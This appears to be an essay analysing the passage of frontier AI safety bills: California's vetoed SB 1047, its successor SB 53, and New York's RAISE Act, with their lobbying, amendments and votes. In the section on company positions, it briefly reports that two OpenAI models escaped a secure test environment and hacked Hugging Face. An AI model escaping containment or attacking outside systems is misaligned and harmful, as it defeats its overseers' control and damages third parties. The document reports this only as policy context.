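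Venture capital investors ran the most public part of the campaign. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter from Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, warning that the bill could "kill California tech". The letter also suggested that developers could go to jail for failing to predict how others would misuse their software. Wiener called this false. Early versions of the bill required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but that would have punished lying to the state, not failing to foresee misuse.

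Not every industry lobbyist tried to kill the bill. Wiener told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that companies had hired "some excellent lobbyists" who suggested useful amendments. Encode's Sunny Gandhi told Goldman that the size of the counter-campaign had surprised the group, which had considered the bill's demands very reasonable and seems to have prepared for a smaller fight.

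In August the opposition spread to prominent Democrats. Eight members of Congress from California asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, calling the risks it addressed hypothetical. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, also opposed it. Members of Congress seldom intervene in state bills. Because these opponents belonged to Newsom's own party, a veto would hurt him less among Democrats than the legislature's votes implied.

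### Attacks on the sponsors' donors

Opponents also attacked the sponsors' funders. They mainly targeted effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do the most good with their resources. Many of them consider AI a threat to human survival. Open Philanthropy, which funded the Center for AI Safety, has close ties to the movement. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a post listing the bill's supporters with links to the movement, including groups that Jaan Tallinn funded. *From the New World*, which opposed the bill, wrote of "Doomer billionaires" paying the salaries of the Center for AI Safety.

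The most specific accusation concerned Hendrycks, who had co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety tools. Pirate Wires argued in July 2024 that he could profit from the demand for safety testing that SB 1047 would create. Hendrycks answered that the bill's audits would check whether developers had done what they promised, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Pirate Wires pointed out that developers might still buy Gray Swan's tools to comply with the law. This was a conflict of interest, although it came from Hendrycks's own business and not from a donor. He soon announced plans to divest, and Astral Codex Ten valued the shares he gave up at about $20 million.

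Ball tried to show that the movement had influenced Wiener for years. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that campaign for more housing, including $500,000 to California YIMBY, which sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. The grants show that Wiener and Open Philanthropy had an ally in common, but they are weak evidence about Wiener's views on AI, especially since he had publicly said those views came from AI company staff and startup founders. Ball argued more convincingly that after ChatGPT's release, legislators wanted advice on AI and turned to effective altruist groups "if only because they were the only ones who showed up". This is close to what Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts, although Ball meant it as a criticism.

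Other critics linked the bill to Elon Musk, a very different donor. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) noted that Hendrycks also advised Musk's company xAI, and it described Musk as a potential ally of Donald Trump. Musk later endorsed the bill.

Supporters made similar accusations in return. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose criticism Pelosi cited, had founded an AI startup that Andreessen Horowitz backed. On the day of the veto, Newsom named Li to a group that would advise the state on AI.

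There is little evidence that the attacks on the sponsors' donors decided the bill's outcome in 2024. The legislature passed the bill after months of these attacks, and Newsom's veto message didn't mention the sponsors or their funding. The attacks may have helped unite the bill's opponents, and some of the same arguments reappeared in later campaigns.

### Anthropic and the August amendments

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that regulation of this kind was premature and that the industry should first agree on voluntary safety policies. But later that summer the company offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. One of its main requests was to drop the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have overseen developers. Wiener said in early August that he was "quite open" to this (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His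 Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*).

Wiener amended the bill on August 15. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, listed the changes:

- The Frontier Model Division disappeared, and an existing state agency took over its most important duties.
- The attorney general could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.
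- False statements about compliance no longer carried a penalty for perjury.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying an existing model had no duties under the bill.
- Developers had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with some redactions.

Most of these changes weakened the bill, but the last one strengthened public oversight. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs". This was milder than an endorsement, but the bill's supporters often treated it as one. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill.

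The industry was therefore divided over SB 1047, as some explanations for the later laws require, but the division was lopsided. The sponsors gave up some of the bill's enforcement powers in exchange for Anthropic's qualified approval, which did not persuade the other large developers to drop their opposition or Newsom to sign the bill.

### The votes

SB 1047 had strong support at every stage in the legislature. LegiScan's *Votes* lists the committee votes, and Bustamante's short legal summary gives all three floor votes.

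| Date in 2024 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 21 | Senate | 32 | 1 |
| June 18 | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 0 |
| July 2 | Assembly judiciary committee | 9 | 1 |
| August 28 | Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Senate, on the amended bill | 30 | 9 |

The number of senators voting no rose from one to nine over the summer, even though Wiener had weakened the bill. That increase may overstate the effect of the opposition's campaign, because the bill lost only two votes in favour. Seven senators had not voted in May, so much of the increase could be abstainers who became opponents. Abstaining has the same practical effect as voting against, because a bill needs a fixed number of votes to pass. In the Assembly, 16 members did not vote. The 48 in favour listed in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* included the Speaker,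 Robert Rivas, and two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis.

The Senate's 30 votes would have been enough to override a veto, but the Assembly was six short of the 54 it needed. The legislature had not overridden a veto since 1979.

Two other technology bills from the same session help show how much SB 1047's sponsors achieved. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and nearly 100 companies from other industries, including Pfizer and Blue Shield of California, lobbied on Bauer-Kahan's bill against discrimination by AI systems. The Senate Appropriations Committee cut the bill back so far that Bauer-Kahan withdrew it. A bill by another legislator, Josh Lowenthal, to fine social media companies for harming children had won unanimous votes until the same committee reduced the fines and made the law harder to trigger, in line with Meta's recommendations. Lowenthal then withdrew the bill.

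SB 1047 passed the legislature despite opposition from some of the same companies. Its sponsors' expertise may have helped, as may Wiener's skill as a legislator, the unions' support and the bill's narrow scope. Insurers and drug companies had little reason to oppose it because it covered only models that cost over $100 million. Two failed bills are not enough to separate these causes, but they show that technology companies could defeat popular bills in the legislature that year. Popularity alone therefore did not guarantee that an AI bill would pass.

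### Why Newsom vetoed it

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe and that a California-only law might be justified. He mainly objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and computing power. Small, specialised models could be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill might give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether a company was using the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

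Newsom was right that the bill would have missed dangerous models that cost less than $100 million. State officials could have adjusted the computing threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold. His complaint about high-risk settings echoed a common argument among opponents that the state should regulate uses of AI instead of the models themselves. Supporters found the veto message hard to take seriously. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that nobody in the debate had asked for the bill to cover small models, and that doing so would have angered the industry more. Regulating uses would also do little about a terrorist who modifies a powerful model and ignores the law.

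Wiener's main complaint was about timing: he said he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while he could still change the bill. Wiener's office had been contacting the administration since at least July, and in August he was making large concessions to Anthropic. If Newsom had objected only to the bill's design, he could easily have asked for amendments then. He may have preferred to stay uncommitted until he saw the final text, but his silence makes it harder to believe that the veto message fully explains his decision.

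Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the veto on the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Astral Codex Ten named Ron Conway, an investor and one of Newsom's largest donors, who apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and had organised other technology leaders against the recall. Two other wealthy opponents of the bill, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, may have had similar influence. But this account came from anonymous supporters of the bill soon after they had lost. It shows that some opponents had unusually good access to Newsom, but not that any of them changed his decision.

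The industry's own explanation for the veto gave its campaign less credit. Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, had predicted the veto on the grounds that Newsom saw technology as a "crown jewel" of the state's economy. Newsom's behaviour fits this explanation. At an event in May, before the opposition's campaign reached its height, he warned legislators against overregulating AI. He began the argument in his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Other Democratic governors also resisted such laws that year. Ned Lamont of Connecticut effectively killed a broad AI bill by threatening to veto it, and Jared Polis of Colorado signed one reluctantly. Conway's help to Newsom in the California recall cannot explain their resistance.

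The best-supported explanation for the veto is therefore Newsom's own reluctance to burden an important industry. Lobbying and personal ties probably reinforced it, and opposition from Pelosi and other Democrats made the veto politically safer. The bill's content mattered too, since a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor that lacked the audits and shutdown requirement. Some opponents did not act for money. Ro Khanna, one of the eight members of Congress who had asked for the veto, told Mission Local in 2026 that he did not regret it and still preferred federal regulation.

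This explanation also shows why the sponsors' expertise helped them much less with Newsom than with Wiener. Technical help is valuable to a politician who already wants a bill, and Newsom gave no sign of wanting this one. The industry's importance to California's economy gave him a reason to listen to it even if it spent nothing on lobbying. The sponsors had no similar advantage, and more money would not have given them one quickly. Astral Codex Ten attributed its side's loss to the decades its opponents had spent building political influence.

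## California's SB 53 in 2025: signed into law

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53. Wiener authored both bills, and Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both. Of all pairs of frontier AI bills, these two come closest to a controlled comparison, but an imperfect one, because one of the sponsors, the text, the companies' positions and the expert advice available to Newsom all changed between them.

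### A new sponsor with familiar staff

The third sponsor of SB 1047, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, did not sponsor SB 53 and does not appear on the legislature's lists of its supporters. The Secure AI Project took its place, but much of the Action Fund's expertise carried over. Thomas Woodside co-founded the Secure AI Project. *Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, introduced him as an Action Fund policy analyst who had worked on SB 1047. Nathan Calvin had moved from the Action Fund to Encode. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) listed SB 53's three sponsors as the bill's "source", the legislature's term for whoever proposed it.

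There is no sign that the sponsors had more money than in 2024. Neither Encode nor the Secure AI Project is known to have had a budget like the Action Fund's. Meanwhile, OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties in a year, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

### From whistleblowers to transparency

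Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a small bill. When the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) analysed it in April, it would protect employees who warned of catastrophic risks and create a consortium to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Wiener had included both ideas in SB 1047. The sponsors argued that ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, whereas an AI company could do something very dangerous without breaking any law. The committee received no opposition in time for its hearing, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May.

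The experts Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047 published their final report on June 17. Fei-Fei Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, that outsiders evaluate models, and that whistleblowers have broader protection. As Transformer pointed out, most of this resembled SB 1047, although the group said little about legal liability. Li had criticised that bill, so opponents could not easily dismiss the report as the work of its supporters.

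Three weeks later, Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency law based on the report. He called the new text "a working draft" and asked for comments, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. In its press release, Encode AI (2025) credited the working group's recommendations and said the bill would turn voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law.

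The sponsors also wrote to legislators, quoting a passage of the report to support each main requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) printed their letter in its July analysis. The letter is a good example of a legislative subsidy because it gave legislators an argument linking the general principles the governor's experts had written to specific clauses. The Senate's floor analysis still reprinted the letter in September, including its praise for a power that Wiener had already removed from the bill.

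The privacy committee, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan still chaired, made the bill stricter in July, as it had done with SB 1047. Wiener agreed to annual third-party audits from 2030, a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers, and penalties that rose with the seriousness of the violation. The committee also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. It limited the bill to developers with over $100 million in annual revenue, a figure it took from a proposal Anthropic had published nine days earlier.

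| Provision | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | SB 1047; in SB 53 before the working group's report, which also recommended it | Enacted, but narrowed |
| CalCompute | Wiener's 2023 outline and SB 1047 | Enacted, subject to funding |
| Published safety framework | SB 1047 and the report | Enacted for the largest developers |
| Public report on each new model | The report | Enacted, with a shorter version for smaller developers |
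| Incident reports to the state | SB 1047 and the report | Enacted, but narrowed |
| Attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers | The report's advice to keep thresholds adaptable | Replaced with recommendations to the legislature |
| Third-party audits | SB 1047 and the report; added to SB 53 by the privacy committee | Removed |
| 24-hour reports of imminent danger | Privacy committee, after comparing SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act | Enacted |

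Most of the law therefore has two plausible sources. The sponsors had campaigned for similar requirements in 2024, and the working group recommended them in 2025. The main exception is CalCompute, which Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action called "a public option for cloud computing". The committee matched nearly every other major part of the bill to a passage in the working group's report, but it cited none for CalCompute.

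The sponsors' text and the committee's differed on audits. In their letter, the sponsors listed four recommendations that SB 53 would carry out, but not independent evaluation. They had backed audits in SB 1047, so they may have left them out to make a second veto less likely. The committee put them back, arguing that the public should not expect developers to grade their own exams.

### What Wiener gave up

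The bill shrank between August 29, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee released it, and September 5, when Wiener made his last amendments. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes and said their purpose was "to address opposition concerns". The most important were:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first offence involving a model that cost $100 million to train could have cost its developer $10 million.
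- Developers had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, only if the theft led to death or injury. They no longer had to report a loss of control that damaged only property, or the first time a model crossed one of their own danger thresholds.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection. So did most employees, because the final text covers only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents.
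- The audit requirement disappeared.
- The revenue threshold for the strictest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer. The state's Department of Technology would instead recommend changes to the legislature.
- Developers could give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they used internally, instead of publishing their assessments.

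Wiener's office would not say who had asked for which change. A spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press, for its article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Wiener said he could not remember many of the details. When the Public Press requested legislative records, the Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

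In a published letter in July, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups complained that the bill defined a catastrophe to include harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident. The September text covers only a single incident. They said that "dangerous capability" and "catastrophic risk" overlapped, and Wiener merged the two. They wanted the bill to exclude publicly available information, federal operations and harms to which a model had not materially contributed, and it now excludes all three. They also objected to the attorney general's power to redefine covered developers. Given how many of the changes match these requests, the letter, or the lobbying that went with it, very likely shaped the final text. The letter also shows that industry lobbyists, like the safety groups, could supply detailed drafting advice.

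The best evidence about the whistleblower provisions comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. He told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm to them if insiders revealed proprietary information. Gandhi defended the narrower protection as a balance between public safety and trade secrets. Other supporters were unhappy with it. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called the change concerning, and Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that if SB 53 were the only AI safety law California ever passed, it would be "nowhere near good enough".

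The industry was divided over revenue thresholds. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties with AI Bill*, citing Politico, attributed the lighter duties for companies below $500 million in revenue partly to the technology industry. But the Chamber of Commerce's coalition opposed any revenue threshold, arguing that a small developer could build a dangerous model. It quoted the working group, which had also warned against thresholds based on a company's size. The final bill included a revenue threshold despite these objections.

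Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for removing the audits. Transformer dated their removal to the week the Appropriations Committee released the bill, and that committee decides privately which bills to hold back. Commenters on the working group's draft had warned that there were too few qualified auditors, which is why the privacy committee had delayed the requirement until 2030. The origin of the $1 million penalty is just as unclear. The trade groups wanted lower penalties, but they called even the new figure excessive. They also failed to get a 60-day period to correct violations. The July amendments had allowed 30 days for the least serious violations, and Wiener seems to have dropped this when he replaced the tiered penalties with a single limit.

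### Where the companies stood

The opposition was much smaller and quieter than in 2024.

| Organisation | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Said its benefits likely outweighed its costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for another way to comply; registered no opposition |
| Google | Opposed | Took no public position |
| Meta | Opposed | Registered no position; praised the law after Newsom signed it |
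| California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed |

The privacy committee's September analysis lists nine opponents of SB 53, all business or trade associations, compared with the 165 opponents of SB 1047 that the San Francisco Public Press counted. More than 50 organisations supported SB 53, including the state labour federation and the University of California. The Omidyar Network is on the Senate's list of supporters, so at least one funder of Encode, a group that worked on the bill, also backed it openly.

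These lists probably understate the developers' opposition, since a company can let a trade association object on its behalf. Transformer reported that companies were complaining mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public.

OpenAI formally opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener in August 2024. A year later, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom to request the federal and European exemptions. That letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), does not name SB 53. OpenAI got little of what it wanted. The final bill lets the state's Office of Emergency Services recognise federal rules as a substitute only if they are at least as strict as California's, and it gives no such status to the European code that OpenAI had agreed to sign.

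Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the final amendments. It had already hired a Sacramento lobbying firm and given Wiener's office what his spokesman called "technical assistance." Anthropic (2025) argued that SB 53 would require all large developers to do what it and several others already did voluntarily, and that without the bill, competition might push companies to disclose less. This safety argument also served Anthropic's commercial interests. But Anthropic said it wanted future rules to require more detail about safety tests and let regulators update the requirements, so it is an unlikely source of the amendment that removed the attorney general's power to do so.

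Other companies supported the law only after the fight over it had ended. Meta called it "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. One AI executive quoted in the article thought such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Under the 2025 amendments, a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so an attack that harmed only computer systems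 might not have to be reported on that ground.

Opponents of regulation also had an advantage in election money. In August 2025, Meta launched a super PAC for California. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed another, Leading the Future. No network of pro-safety super PACs existed yet, so safety funders' money cannot have helped SB 53 by making legislators less afraid of industry spending.

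### The votes and the signature

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records the votes on SB 53, which look much like those on SB 1047.

| Stage | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| First Senate vote | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| Assembly vote | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Final Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |
| Governor | Vetoed, September 29 | Signed, September 29 |

The Senate first voted on SB 53 when it covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute. After it became a transparency bill, almost as many senators voted against it as had voted against the final version of SB 1047. The weaker text, and whatever the sponsors had learned, gained no votes in the Senate. The bill did better in the Assembly, where Bauer-Kahan presented it on the floor, and it passed both houses with more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. But the legislature had also passed SB 1047 comfortably, so these votes do not explain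 why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing the earlier bill.

### Why Newsom signed this bill

The sponsors' resources are the weakest explanation for SB 53's passage. Their best-funded AI group had left, and OpenAI had added lobbyists. Unless the new sponsors' 2025 accounts show a large increase in spending, the safety side had less money than during its earlier, unsuccessful campaign.

In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 mainly for covering only the largest and most expensive models. Wiener did not fix this in SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and concentrates even more on the biggest developers by reserving its strictest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition quoted the veto message to make this point in July. Newsom signed the bill anyway, which suggests that this objection had not been decisive in 2024.

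SB 53 did address two of Newsom's other complaints. He had said SB 1047 applied strict standards to even basic uses of large models. SB 53 sets no technical standards and instead requires developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. He had also asked for rules based on evidence, and he now had a report from experts he had selected. His office called the law "responsive" to the experts' recommendations in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

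Newsom's administration had also helped to revise the bill, which made him much less likely to veto it. In the same announcement, Wiener thanked the administration for "working with us to refine the legislation". In 2024, by contrast, Wiener had heard Newsom's criticisms only with the veto.

It is hard to tell whether the working group's report or the bill's weaker text did more to persuade Newsom to sign, because he received both together. The report recommended third-party evaluation and protection for contractors, but the bill lost its provisions on both. The requirements that survived best were the ones closest to what large developers already did, such as publishing safety frameworks and reports on new models. This suggests the weaker text mattered more. But without the report, even a mild bill might have looked like a second attempt at SB 1047, and Newsom would have had less political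 cover for signing it.

The bill's text also seems to explain much of the change in the industry's position. Startups and their investors had led the public campaign against SB 1047, and SB 53 required very little of startups. The large developers no longer faced audits or liability for catastrophic harm. Anthropic's endorsement was firmer than its 2024 letter, so Newsom could point to a leading California developer that wanted the law. The endorsement may have helped, but Anthropic's qualified approval had not saved SB 1047, and most of the other large developers withheld their support in both years.

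In July 2025, the US Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Encode AI said it had led five open letters against the ban, together representing more than 150 organisations. Newsom, a possible presidential candidate, could now present SB 53 as California acting where Washington had failed, and he did so in his announcement. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, put the chance of Newsom signing SB 53 at about 75% in early September, before Anthropic endorsed it and before the final votes.

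The sponsors may also have learned from their defeat. The 2025 campaign began with the least controversial parts of SB 1047, expanded the bill only after the governor's experts had reported, and then quoted their report to defend the bill. This was a much better approach to a reluctant governor than the one from 2024. But Wiener could have devised it without the sponsors, and it depended on a report that Newsom had commissioned for his own reasons.

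The grants most plausibly helped by keeping experienced people working on the issue after the veto. Calvin, Woodside and Gandhi had all spent 2024 on SB 1047 and were available to work on its successor. Few legislative offices could have kept people with that much specialist knowledge on staff between the two bills.

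## New York's RAISE Act: signed after amendment

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to replace nearly all of its text with language based on SB 53. Two Democratic legislators, Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the bill. Bores, a former software engineer, needed less technical help than most legislators, so New York offers weaker support than California for the idea that safety groups' expertise made up for their lack of money.

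### The bill Bores drafted

Bores told Tech Brew (*New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety*, 2025) that he wrote a first draft of the bill in August 2024 and sent it to all the major AI developers. He revised it after their comments, sent out a second version in December and received more comments. *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, a fundraising appeal by an AI safety donor, says Bores made AI safety his first priority after seeing Newsom veto SB 1047. By Bores's own dates, he had started the bill at least a month before the veto, though the veto may have made it more urgent.

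He has a master's degree in computer science, focused on machine learning, and spent almost a decade in the technology industry. He worked at a startup that used early transformers, the design behind today's language models. He said the bill was needed because AI companies had not lived up to the voluntary safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

*N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, Government Technology's reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, traced the safety plans and outside audits in an unpublished draft of Bores's bill to California's SB 1047. The draft also kept SB 1047's thresholds for computing power and training cost. Bores left out the shutdown requirement, the new state body and the public computing cluster, and said he had studied the criticism of the California bill. SB 1047's sponsors had used donors' money to help work out its technical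 details, and a legislator in another state could reuse that work for free. Safety funders may therefore have helped to write the RAISE Act before any group they funded lobbied for it in Albany.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as published in March 2025, required large developers to publish a safety protocol and hire an independent auditor every year. They could not release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and could not punish employees or contractors who reported serious dangers.

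### What disappeared before the vote

Legislators removed both the audits and the whistleblower protections when they amended the bill in May and June, before voting on it. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reported concerns about the cost and effectiveness of audits. Bores said the industry had refused to accept them, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. His office argued that New York's labour law already covered most of the same conduct as the whistleblower protections. Because Bores had already conceded the audits to developers, Hochul had no audit requirement to remove when she began negotiating six months later.

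The penalties changed too. The March version set the maximum fine at 5% of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, rising to 15% for repeat violations. The passed bill, as published by the New York State Senate, has fixed limits of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. The maximums are the same under both versions for a developer that has spent $200 million. For one that has spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million, so the change favoured the largest companies.

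The bill still banned the release of unreasonably risky models, which SB 53 never did. Both houses passed it on June 12, and its Senate co-sponsors included two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo.

Getting a vote at all was an achievement, because in New York the Assembly speaker and the Senate majority leader decide which bills reach the floor. The fundraising appeal credited Bores with spending "a huge amount of political capital" to persuade them, despite an implied threat that technology companies would spend against legislators who helped. Its author was asking readers to give Bores up to $7,000 each, so had good reason to praise him. But the account fits the federal research on lobbying, in which allies inside government mattered more than budgets, and a grant to a nonprofit cannot buy the standing a legislator has with party leaders.

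### What the safety groups contributed

Encode and the Secure AI Project endorsed the bill, according to the notes for *Tame the Beast Now*, a podcast episode with Bores. Encode lists the law among its "recent wins". An interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with roots in effective altruism, described it as one of the laws Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, had helped pass.

Published accounts of the bill do not show how much either group spent in Albany or which clauses, if any, it suggested. When Bores described the drafting to Tech Brew and Transformer, he talked about the companies' comments and mentioned no safety group. The fundraising appeal's author had spoken to several AI policy experts who had worked with Bores, so he did take some outside advice. In California, the sponsors' letter to legislators shows how they argued for each part of SB 53. There is no comparable document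 for New York, so any claim that safety groups shaped the RAISE Act rests mostly on the word of those groups and their allies.

Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* lists labour groups, some startups and investors, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton among the bill's other supporters. It also cites a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the legislation, but omits who paid for the poll and how the question was worded. In December, the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and a group called ParentsTogether sent Hochul a letter from more than 150 parents. The letter, which The Tech Oversight Project (2025) quoted after the signing, stressed the stakes for "kids, parents, and families". The RAISE Act addresses mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, so these parents, like the actors who supported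 SB 1047, backed a bill that did little about their most immediate worries.

### The campaign against the bill

Opponents organised late in the session. In May 2025, a group of associations wrote to legislative leaders that the bill would "impose unworkable burdens on technology developers". The R Street Institute published the letter as *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). New York venture capitalists sent their own letter on May 29. In June, the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups and venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz, circulated a memo against the RAISE Act and other AI bills.

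The network's spending is the best documented on either side. Transformer found state records of lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for 2025. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting supporters and organising petitions. The network also spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the RAISE Act and between $57,000 and $70,000 on Facebook advertisements, some of which gave readers a form letter to send to the governor.

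That comes to roughly $370,000 for one opposition group in one state, although the lobbying contracts also covered other AI bills. It is more than two-thirds of the grant that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that year for all of Encode's work. The network was only part of the opposition. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress also fought it. The bill's sponsors said technology companies had spent "millions" on lobbying, and the San Francisco Public Press described a multimillion-dollar campaign, although that campaign covered both coasts. The exact total is unclear, but safety funders are very unlikely to have matched it.

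Bores distinguished the developers, some of which gave him detailed comments, from the Californian venture capital groups that declined to comment on his drafts and later paid to defeat the bill. As with SB 1047, investors led the public opposition while at least some of the companies the bill would regulate negotiated over its wording.

### Hochul's rewrite

Through a custom called chapter amendments, a New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill changing it. MultiState reported that Governor Hochul had used chapter amendments more than any of her predecessors, on about one bill in seven. By another custom, the legislature holds a controversial bill until the governor asks for it, often at the end of the year. The opponents who had failed to stop the RAISE Act in June therefore had six more months to lobby Hochul.

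In November, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network were still pressing Hochul to veto the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). That month the industry-backed super PAC Leading the Future named Bores, by then a candidate for Congress, as its first target.

In early December, Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with SB 53, almost word for word. Lapowsky reported this in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, citing two people who had seen the proposal. The news came in the same week as the super PAC's first advertisement against Bores, which attacked the RAISE Act by name. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," one of the two people said. But Bores had recently held a fundraiser that collected $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect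 on government decisions.

The timing makes fear of the super PAC a weaker explanation. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post by a supporter of the bill, quotes Hochul as already saying in September that "it's hard when one state has a set of rules" and another state has its own. In October, after Newsom signed SB 53, the president of a technology trade association asked her to bring the RAISE Act closer to it. Leading the Future had existed since August, so she may have had it in mind throughout, but she had a reason to want matching rules before it targeted Bores. President Trump was also threatening an executive order against state AI laws, and copying California may have looked like the safest way to sign a bill at all.

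Hochul justified her changes in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by saying that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The criticism has some merit, since the passed bill never defined an "unreasonable" risk, but it does not explain why she also wanted much lower fines. According to Lapowsky's sources, her proposal went further than the local industry's lobbying group, Tech:NYC, had asked, because the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's.

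Legislators at first refused the rewrite, then accepted it as a starting point and bargained for additions, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, and the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

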